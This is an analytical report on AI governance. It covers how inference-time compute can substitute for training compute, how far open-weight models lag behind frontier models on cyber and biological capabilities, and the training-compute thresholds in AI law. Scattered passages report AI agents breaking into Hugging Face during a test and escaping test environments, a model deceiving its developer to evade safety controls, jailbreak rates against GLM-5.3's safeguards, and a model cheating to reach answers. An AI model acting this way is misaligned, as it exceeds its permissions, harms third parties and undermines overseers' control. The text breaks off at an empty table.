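A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has an even chance of solving it within 69 tries, if the tries are independent. In practice, a model tends to repeat its errors, so the gains from more tries level off sooner than this calculation predicts. The user also has to pick out the correct answer. Automatic tests can do this for a computer program, but testing a thousand laboratory procedures is expensive.

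### The exchange rate between training and running

*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimates how much inference compute can replace training compute. Within a certain range, a model trained with less compute can perform as well as one trained with more if it uses more compute per answer. Towards either end of that range, adding more of one kind of compute no longer makes up for having less of the other. The estimates vary by task.

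| Kind of task | Saving in training compute | Extra compute per answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most language tasks, except those needing specific facts or very narrow skills | about 10× | 10–100× |
| Tasks that need step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts | about 100× | 100–1,000× |
| Tasks where checking is cheap and failure costs little | 1,000–10,000× | 100,000–1,000,000× |

Villalobos and Atkinson found the largest savings only in coding problems and formal mathematical proofs, though they thought hacking might also qualify. They had low confidence in these figures because they extended a trend over twice the range of their data, and because performance on an easier mathematics test levelled off. Hacking qualifies only partly, because an attacker can easily test an exploit on a private copy of the software, but failed attempts on a live target may alert the defenders.

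Using more compute to run a model and less to train it can be worthwhile because a single answer takes so little compute. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, while generating one token with it took about 3 × 10¹¹, so the training run used about as much compute as generating a trillion tokens.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord drew out the consequences for regulation. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb:

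effective orders of magnitude = orders of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of inference.

By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute has an effective size of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8 orders of magnitude, so it performs roughly like a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. A developer could stay under a legal threshold and still offer the performance that the threshold was meant to cover. This example is extreme. Villalobos and Atkinson expected that, on ordinary tasks, even several techniques combined would reduce the training compute needed by at most two or three orders of magnitude.

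### High costs for many users, low costs for a few

According to Ord, developers might spend the extra inference compute at deployment, when customers use the model, or during training, to make data for the next model.

A model that needs a lot of inference compute to perform well is expensive to use. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model could then run millions of copies of it. If each copy needs a hundred times more compute, the same chips can run only 1% as many. A thief who steals the weights, or a company that downloads an open-weight model, avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for the compute to produce each answer. Ord therefore expected stolen and released weights to become less valuable, and less dangerous in the hands of people with few chips.

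However, the compute needed depends on how many answers someone wants. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, roughly the size that an efficient training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce, and writes ten million tokens per question instead of a thousand. At two operations per parameter per token, answering a thousand questions would take 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about ten weeks on one A100 at its rated speed. Answering one question a day for each of 300 million people would take 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP every day, several times what Anthropic used to train most of its 2026 models. The compute needed to run the model would keep a thief from competing with the leading companies, but it would do little to stop one who wanted a few dangerous answers.

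Ord added this exception in the October 2025 revision of *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. He writes that more models would be good enough for a thief interested in a small number of tasks, such as getting information needed for chemical or biological weapons. Finding software flaws is probably a better example than biology, where the thief can't easily check the answers.

The revision is also milder about thresholds. In February Ord wrote that inference scaling would "derail the current paradigm of AI governance via training compute thresholds", and in October that it could "potentially undermine" them. He changed the start of a heading from "Breaking the strategy" to "Complicate the strategy", and wrote that the value of weights would fall only "somewhat". He kept the example of a 10²⁴ model performing like a 10²⁷ one, but added that regulators need not abandon thresholds. Models trained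 with a lot of compute also gain from inference scaling, so the most capable models will probably still be among them.

A regulator applying a frontier ceiling is looking for the strongest models and can still start with the largest training runs. A capability floor is meant to cover every model that can do a particular dangerous thing, so the regulator also has to consider smaller models run with a lot of compute.

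### Testing the exchange rate

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, checked Ord's argument against test results while on a fellowship at MIRI. He combined scores and token counts from Artificial Analysis with training-compute figures from Epoch AI, many of which are estimates. The main tests were GPQA, AIME, Humanity's Last Exam (a set of expert questions), and a test of reasoning over long documents. He grouped the results by the number of tokens the models wrote and averaged the ten best scores in each group.

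Scores rose with more tokens and then levelled off for models from every half-year. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. The useful number of tokens generally grew over time, but the gain from each additional token showed no consistent trend. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training compute still limits what inference can achieve, so thresholds remain useful.

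He estimates that cutting training compute by one order of magnitude requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute. In his example, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on GPQA, while models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. Those figures differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, whereas 1.4 orders would be a factor of 25. Both factors are within Villalobos and Atkinson's range for most language tasks, so the discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion, but in the example inference is a somewhat better substitute for training than he reports.

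He also compares tokens rather than operations. Under Chinchilla scaling, a model trained with ten times the compute has about three times as many parameters, so each token takes about three times as much compute to generate. If that held for these models, the smaller ones would need only four or five times as much inference compute as the larger ones, not 14 times.

The comparison also mixes models of different ages. If the models trained with more compute were mostly newer, some of their advantage came from better methods. If the smaller models included recent ones distilled from stronger models, the comparison would understate the advantage of more compute. The data are too sparse to separate these effects.

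OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on the same day, so age does not confound a comparison between them. The larger took about nine times as much compute to train and scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests AI agents, the smaller model gained more. These gains are estimated from only two settings, low and high reasoning effort.

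Ruiloba Portilla finds that the larger model tends to gain more from extra tokens on harder tests. He also says that inference replaces training best on harder and longer tasks, but his result suggests the opposite. If extra tokens help the small model least on hard tasks, they are a poor substitute for training on those tasks.

### Where the plateaus come from

The levelling-off may partly reflect how people run the tests. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), note that time limits, step limits and a single chance to answer can all produce a plateau. They tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with token budgets ten to a thousand times larger than usual. When a model's working text grew too long, the system replaced the earlier parts with a summary so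 the model could continue. Models could submit up to 999 answers, and in some runs the researchers told them whether each was correct.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of its short cybersecurity tasks only when they had at least ten million tokens, and some tasks took as many as 50 million. AISI also estimates that, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the best recent models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they succeed at the same rate on tasks that would take about 14 hours. On HealthBench, a test of medical questions, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget.

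AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work and recover from mistakes, for example by running code or testing an exploit. This matches the difference Villalobos and Atkinson found. AISI told models when they had completed a cyber task, which made the tests easier, but an attacker often gets similar feedback when an exploit works.

These results show that a test with a small budget can badly underestimate what a model will do for someone willing to pay more. Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did, so inference often multiplies the benefits of training. The results don't show that a weak model can match a strong one just by running longer.

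Developers can also raise the plateau through reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to make good use of longer reasoning. How much compute this takes is uncertain. Ord estimated from the chart OpenAI published with o1 that reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions this estimate because the chart's compute axis has no numbers and better methods have probably made reinforcement learning more efficient since. If reinforcement learning needs less compute than Ord estimated, a fairly small amount of extra training could let an open-weight model make good use of much more inference compute than it could at release.

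### Turning expensive answers into training data

In Ord's other case, a developer spends the extra inference compute during training. A model reasons at length or makes many attempts, and the developer keeps the best answers as training data. This is distillation with the developer's own model as the teacher. Used once, it mainly gives the developer more good data. A developer could also repeat it, training a new model to match those answers without the long reasoning, then letting the new model reason at length to produce better ones. Researchers call the repeated process iterated distillation and amplification.

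DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero learned this way. Its network suggested moves, and a search procedure ran the network thousands of times to look further ahead. The search found better moves than the network alone, and DeepMind trained the network to predict them. After 36 hours the program surpassed the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days its rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, and a rating of 3,055 is about the level of a human professional. The network had learned much of what the search had found, so it could play well with very little inference.

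Language models may not improve as far through this cycle as Go programs did, because Go has a clear winner and most questions don't have an equally clear answer. Ord says the process could level off quickly, and in October he added that the lack of a successful example with language models is a reason for caution. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for the cycle are in place. Developers have been making models smaller relative to their training compute, by a factor of about 0.58 a year compared with Chinchilla scaling, and smaller models can produce training data with less compute. But developers also build small models to serve customers cheaply, so this trend is weak evidence that anyone is running the cycle.

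If a developer could do the compute-heavy reasoning once and capture its benefit by training a small model on the results, inference would permanently lower a capability floor. Once the developer published the model, everyone who downloaded it would get that benefit with little compute.

### How fast running costs fall

Published estimates of how fast these costs fall differ widely. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis index, Ruiloba Portilla calculated the cost of running the whole index with the cheapest model that reached that score, and found a median fall of 73-fold a year. The weighted average was 32,000-fold, because the first data point at one score was o1, which was exceptionally expensive. Without that score, it was 27-fold.

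Epoch AI gives a much lower rate, with the cost of a fixed level of capability falling about five- to tenfold a year. In one example, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, took 43 million tokens with a model released in April 2025 and 5 million with one released that December. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. The table applies these rates to a task that costs $1 million in inference today.

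| Yearly fall in cost | After one year | After two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5× (Epoch AI, low) | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| 10× (Epoch AI, high) | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| 27× (Ruiloba Portilla, without the o1 score) | $37,000 | $1,400 |
| 73× (Ruiloba Portilla, median) | $13,700 | $190 |

The lower rates are safer to rely on. Ruiloba Portilla's estimates, like Scher's estimates of catch-up progress, follow record-setting models and depend heavily on where each series starts. Epoch AI warns that even its own range may be too high, because distilled models do better on benchmarks than in general use, and there may be a size below which no model can act as a capable agent. All of these figures measure prices, which also fall because of cheaper chips and competition among sellers, so the number of operations needed probably falls more slowly.

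### What this changes for misuse and accidents

For misuse, a capability floor depends on both the compute needed to train a model and the compute needed to run it for the task. Many combinations of the two can reach the same capability. A group with modest training compute might make up for it by using a lot of compute to run the model, at least for tasks that are easy to check. A group using an open-weight model needs only the compute to run it. A capability that seems too expensive for criminals when a model comes out may be affordable a year or two later, even if nobody trains another model.

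A regulator therefore has to set its training-compute threshold lower, to leave a margin. Suppose it wants to catch every model that could perform like one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, and attackers can make good use of 100 times the normal inference compute. By Ord's rule, that extra inference is equivalent to 1.4 orders of magnitude more training compute, so the threshold would have to drop to about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If extra inference stops helping sooner, as it does on medical questions, the margin can be smaller.

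Accident risk depends on how much compute a developer uses to run its own model, as well as how much it used for training. Villalobos and Atkinson expected companies to sell cheap versions of their models and keep more capable high-inference versions for internal use, perhaps to speed up AI research. A model that was safe in tests at an ordinary inference budget might then show new abilities at a hundred times that budget, with no change in its training compute. Internal use has already gone wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a test. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

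High running costs could also make accidents less likely for a time. Ord suggests that the first systems to match human workers might cost more than the people they would replace. Researchers could then study a few copies before companies could afford to run millions.

### Laws that start from training

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU's AI Act, the revoked American executive order and Britain's emerging non-statutory code. All three use training compute to decide which models are subject to duties, and none attaches a duty to inference. The comparison leaves out American state laws.

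Ord notes that the code of practice accompanying the EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to account for inference compute, so Ansari's description of the EU regime as silent on inference needs some qualification. But a developer whose model falls below the threshold takes on no extra duties, however much it spends on running the model. Ord also points out that the Act requires oversight only when a company places a model on the EU market. A company could therefore greatly improve a model for internal use without outsiders knowing.

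In February 2025 Ord warned that adding inference compute to the threshold would shift the law from regulating dangerous models to regulating dangerous uses, because the same model would be above the threshold for one user and below it for another. He suggested adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to benefit from heavy inference. He acknowledged that this would make the rule more complex and its boundary less clear.

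Changing the tests would be easier. Ord wants regulators to assess models on the assumption that users will have large inference budgets. AISI recommends reporting performance as a curve across budgets, since a score that is still rising at the largest budget is only a lower bound on what the model can do. *The Inference Gap* also proposes keeping records of a model's reasoning in regulated applications, but warns that the visible reasoning may not accurately show how the model reached its answer. Tests with budgets of up to 100 million tokens per attempt are expensive, though, and AISI does not yet know whether cheaper runs can predict their results. A regulator could afford these tests for a few frontier models, but probably not for every small model that someone might run for longer.

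Ord thinks it would be very valuable to make developers disclose the current capabilities of the models they keep internal and their near-term plans to improve them. He also mentions regulating the company as a whole instead of each model. Such rules could cover heavy internal use by the few leading developers, but not someone running an open-weight model on rented chips. Ansari finds that 15 of 20 possible ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference already have commercial technology behind them, but rates none adequate against a state that runs the model itself.

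## How far smaller actors lag in cyber and biological capabilities

Extra inference compute helps only people who have a capable model to run. Few can train one, so most must wait until a developer publishes the weights of such a model. People who want rules set at a capability floor expect that wait to be short. Several groups have measured it for cyberattacks, and most of their estimates fall between four and eight months. Nobody has a comparable figure for biological weapons.

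### Cyberattacks

In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two leading Chinese open-weight models with closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

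One set of tests had 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and web security. A data analyst could do the easiest, and the hardest usually need someone with ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at every difficulty level, though both were four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other tests were simulated company networks that a model had to attack from start to finish without help. One has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it came out, so V4-Pro lags by more than seven months on long attacks. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has few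 such networks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The networks also had no defenders.

AISI warns against inferring a lag in other capabilities from these results. It also declines to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

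Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 can build a complete working attack on its own, as Mythos Preview could about five months earlier. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, also found the model strong. It completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model (Help Net Security, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026). Irregular had seen closed models begin the same progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

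Open-weight models may be closer to the frontier at finding software flaws than at exploiting them. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed both at turning flaws into attacks. Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed by much more on the same attack-building benchmark. It scored 32%, according to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, while the leading American models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder. The evidence that open-weight models are closer at finding flaws is weak, because it comes from a developer's tests of its own model.

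Some of GLM-5.3's apparent skill at finding software flaws comes from memory. When Irregular asked the model to find flaws planted in open-source code, code it remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Those runs probably overstate how well the model would do on unfamiliar software. Irregular had seen closed models rely on remembered code too, so this doesn't show that the true lag is longer.

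### How the estimates compare

Epoch AI measures general ability with an index of many benchmarks. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculated the index many times from resampled results and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. Under this test, which favors open models, the average lag is four months. It rises to six if the open model simply has to score higher.

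Epoch AI thinks even this may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to public ones, and leading companies don't always release their best models.

Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested AI models on 291 hacking tasks and had ten security professionals judge how long the tasks take people. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the length of task that leading models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models are about 5.7 months behind. Open models can therefore handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models can.

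The table adds results from Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, which used a version of Epoch AI's index limited to cyber tests. It also adds two US government assessments of general ability. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports one of these.

| What the test measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
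| --- | --- | --- |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| Cyber tasks (Lyptus Research) | open models generally | 5.7 months |
| Cyber index (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | best available each day | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
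| General ability (CAISI) | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| General ability (Digital Watch) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8 months |

A model can lag by different amounts in different skills. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 performed like a December 2025 model overall but like a February 2026 model in cybersecurity. A government that planned its defences around a general index would have overestimated how long it had to prepare for hacking, and it might underestimate how long it has for another skill.

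For cyberattacks, the measurements largely support the worry about misuse. By September, anyone could download a model with some of the abilities that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview in April.

### What a lag does not measure

These lags measure the time between the release of a closed model and the release of a comparable open-weight model. They don't show how long a small group would need to train such a model itself, or the minimum compute needed to match the closed model. Under the diffusion model of Pilz and colleagues, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget would take years to match the leader's capabilities. The measured lags are much shorter because large, well-funded companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai release the weights of their models, and perhaps because those companies learned from the leaders through distillation.

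Compute estimates exist for a few of the models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. It scored 148 on the general index in January 2026. GPT-5, which took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, had scored 150 the previous August. On these figures, Moonshot nearly matched GPT-5 within six months using about a ninth to a twelfth of the compute. But Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 compute estimate speculative, and a small error in the scores could change which earlier model Kimi K2.5 should be compared with.

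GLM-5.3 is a harder case. It came out two months after GLM-5.2 and shares its base model, so "every gain comes from post-training," according to Z.ai's announcement as quoted by SemiAnalysis. The two models used the same pretraining compute but have different cyber skills, and without a figure for post-training compute, nobody can say how much more compute the newer model's skills took.

Measuring the lag by published weights also leaves out the hardware needed to run them, though renting removes much of that obstacle. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack, using 100 million tokens, cost about $46 at list prices with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before the fixes reached users,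 at about $1,000 per attack.

A provider might notice someone abusing a rented model. Running a model at home avoids that, but the largest models don't fit on a home computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer GPU matched leading performance within a year. That finding covers general ability and predates the 2026 jump in cyber skills. Small models also tend to lose broad knowledge first, so a home user may have to wait longer for skills that need a lot of it.

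### Novices in a biology laboratory

In biology, results on written tasks look alarming. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says models first reached its baseline for PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in 2024 and now exceed it by up to 60%. AISI also found that models do better than such experts at writing laboratory protocols and solving problems that come up in experiments. The same report estimates that open-weight models generally lag by four to eight months. If that lag holds in biology, open-weight models would have passed the expert baseline during 2025, but AISI warns against this kind of assumption in its cyber study.

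Good written answers from a language model may not be enough to make a novice competent in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, published in February 2026, of 153 participants with little laboratory experience. One group could use language models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. The main measure was whether participants completed a set of laboratory tasks, and 5.2% of the group with AI did so, compared with 6.6% of the group without it.

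Those percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It is much weaker evidence that the models gave no help, because with so few successes, a trial of this size would probably fail to detect a true doubling of the success rate.

The trial also doesn't show how much newer models help. No comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared, so the public evidence on them comes mostly from their developers. In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to make novel chemical or biological weapons.

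The trial is about novices and the system card is about people who already have money and skills, so they don't conflict but describe two capabilities, each with its own floor. Anthropic's statement implies that frontier models have already reached the floor for the well-resourced group, and that the wait for comparable open-weight models has begun. Frontier models may not have reached the floor for novices. The trial fits Kapoor and Narayanan's point that a biological attacker needs practical skill as well as a model.

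### Specialised biological models

Besides general language models, there is concern about models that learn from DNA and protein sequences and predict how a protein folds or propose new ones. Most of this work serves medicine and basic research. These models can be small because they learn from one kind of data instead of most of the written internet.

The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report to the government any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or more than 10²³ FLOP if it was trained primarily on biological sequence data. These thresholds were to apply until officials wrote better technical criteria. At 2024 rental prices, a run of 10²³ FLOP cost about $70,000, which a university laboratory could afford. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, ten times the biological threshold and a hundredth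 of the general one.

A separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological data makes sense, since the general one would have missed all of them. Its compute figure is harder to defend. The first AlphaFold changed its field with a thousandth of that compute, so a small model can matter a great deal. A large model may be harmless, depending on what its developers trained it to predict and which data they left out. The rule would also have missed a general language model fine-tuned on biological data, because most of its training data would still have been ordinary text.

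Specialised models also fit the pattern of a lag poorly. Academic developers often publish the weights with the paper, so there may be no period in which only the leaders have the capability. But users usually need training in biology to choose the inputs and judge the results, so these models are probably more useful to a skilled attacker than to the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial.

### What the floor would be in FLOP

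The best available figure for cyberattacks combines two sources. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on AISI's short tasks, and Epoch AI estimates that it took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The floor for that level of skill was therefore at most about 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2026, when V4-Pro came out. If the floor falls three- to sixteenfold a year, the upper bound a year later would be between 6 × 10²³ and 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. These bounds apply to a developer who could learn from existing models.

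This limit is also for the wrong skill. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on short tasks, but that is well short of building complete attacks as Mythos Preview does, and V4-Pro did much worse on long attacks. GLM-5.3 would be the better reference, but Epoch AI lists no training compute for its predecessors, GLM-5 and GLM-5.1, so even an upper limit on the compute for the more worrying capability would be a guess.

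The capability floor is less well established for biology than for cyberattacks. Setting an upper limit on it requires a model shown to have the dangerous capability and a figure for that model's training compute. No trial has yet found such a model for novices. Mythos 5 might qualify for well-resourced groups if Anthropic's claims are accepted, but outsiders can't check its training compute. Specialised models range from 10²⁰ to at least 10²⁴ FLOP, and no one has published a test showing where in that range they become dangerous. A floor written into law today could be wrong by an order of magnitude for cyberattacks and by several for biology.

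## Where the compute line is drawn and what it catches

Estimates of a capability floor can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, but a law that relies on training compute still needs a threshold. Legislators have so far chosen 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, and one proposal goes as low as 10²². In late 2026, Americans were debating whether to lower the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵.

### Thresholds in force and proposed

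| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Type | What follows above it | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Trigger | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to test the model and report incidents | In force |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Trigger | Public reports on models and reports of serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ in the text passed in 2025 | Trigger | Safety plans and incident reports | Enacted, then amended |
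| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological models | Trigger | Reports to the government | Revoked |
| Anthropic's framework | 10²⁵, for large developers only | Trigger | Outside testing; the government could block a model | Proposed June 2026 |
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10²⁴ | Cap | Ban on training | Proposed |
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10²³ of post-training | Cap | Ban on further training of an existing model | Proposed |
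| MIRI's draft agreement | 10²² | Trigger | Declaration, approval and oversight | Proposed |

The EU's threshold is the most flexible of those in force. A developer whose model exceeds it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as test results or the number of business users.

SB 53 has two tiers. Anyone who has trained or begun to train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP is a frontier developer and must publish a report on the model and tell the state about serious incidents, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Only developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million the year before must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular assessments of the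 risks from using their models internally. Illinois has a similar law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI, finds that all three states concentrate on transparency, safety plans and incident reports.

MIRI's lower thresholds, which Ruiloba Portilla describes, would cover many more training runs. Ten A100 chips at their rated speed would pass 10²² FLOP in about five weeks, so many university laboratories would need approval. The separate limit on post-training would cover compute that is left out of rules based only on pretraining. But even a threshold of 10²² FLOP would miss some distillation, because fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter student model on R1's answers takes less than a tenth of that.

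### The argument over 10²⁵ and 10²⁶

Anthropic supported SB 53, but in June 2026 it proposed a stricter federal scheme. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the scheme would apply to developers who train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that in October Politico obtained a draft bill based on the scheme. David Sacks, the former Trump adviser, attacked the bill a day later. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes part of his post, in which he questioned whether 10²⁵ FLOP was still the frontier and predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

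UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) summarises the principles for federal legislation that Amodei published on 30 November. EconoTimes reports Sacks's argument that leading models use about a hundred times the proposed compute threshold, so the rule would burden developers of much weaker models. Sacks also argued that rich companies could absorb the costs more easily than small ones.

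Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December that outsiders overestimate the compute behind Claude, and that some of the 2026 models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP had advanced the frontier (ITHome, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*). A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could therefore miss very capable models. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected progress to speed up as AI systems did more of the research.

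No outsider has verified either man's figure. Sacks's 10²⁷ may be right for a few of the largest models, but it is probably too high for the typical one. In October 2025, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy at least 200,000 GPUs. OpenAI began that year with about 500,000 and needed many of them to serve customers. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than the model before it. Companies have since bought many more chips, so a 10²⁷ run was more feasible in 2026, though that doesn't mean anyone carried one out.

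McCandlish should know the figure, but his company wants Congress to adopt the lower threshold. On the other hand, he acknowledged that publishing the figure would help Anthropic's competitors. He also said that a threshold of 10²⁵ might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he believes it trains its models more efficiently. ITHome doesn't say whether his count includes reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which could push some models above 10²⁶.

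Sacks's complaint depends less on the true size of leading models than on the exemption for small companies. A well-funded start-up can afford a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, so a compute threshold alone would reach many small firms. The June framework would exempt them until they became large. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, attributes the revenue and spending tests to the framework and notes that the bill is an early, private draft. Sacks's objection is strong if the bill omits these tests; otherwise, he is describing what might happen as start-ups grow.

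McCandlish's point is a problem for a frontier ceiling, which assumes that the largest training runs produce the most capable models. If some of the best models of 2026 took less compute to train than weaker competitors, a regulator who starts with the largest runs will not always find the most capable ones.

### The Hugging Face break-in and California's review

As an example, McCandlish said the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell outside regulation because the rules relied on the 10²⁶ threshold. The claim is hard to check because ITHome gives no training figure for the models involved and McCandlish conceded that Anthropic can't see other developers' data.

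SB 53 might not have covered the incident even with a lower compute threshold, because it also limits which incidents developers have to report. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the law covers only incidents involving deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", such as a biological weapon or more than $1 billion of damage. The break-in did not reach that level. National Law Review mentions another category, in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls. Agents that escape from a test environment might fall into it, but only if their model was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

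Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of the law in September, after this and similar incidents. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. It has no legal force until the legislature acts. According to the podcast host Rob Wiblin's summary, *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, companies would have to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone, usually within two days instead of 15. Including harmless cases would fix the problem with the definition of an incident.

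None of the recommendations that Wiblin and Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) describe would change the 10²⁶ figure. It is also unclear which developers would have to follow the new standards. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) promises them for "all AI developers", while Wiblin and UA.News describe standards for large developers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists the choice of companies among the decisions California still has to make. If the legislature keeps the existing definition, a company whose models all stay below 10²⁶ FLOP would be exempt from both the old duties and the new ones.

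Jefferson Public Radio reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over the attacks. A lawsuit doesn't depend on how much compute went into a model, but it comes after the harm.

### What each step down adds

Lowering a threshold brings in more models, and the reason for watching them changes as the threshold falls. The examples in the table are based mostly on Epoch AI's estimates, and the costs use the same 2024 rental prices as earlier.

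| Threshold (FLOP) | Cost of a run this size | Examples of models it adds | Main worry about them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
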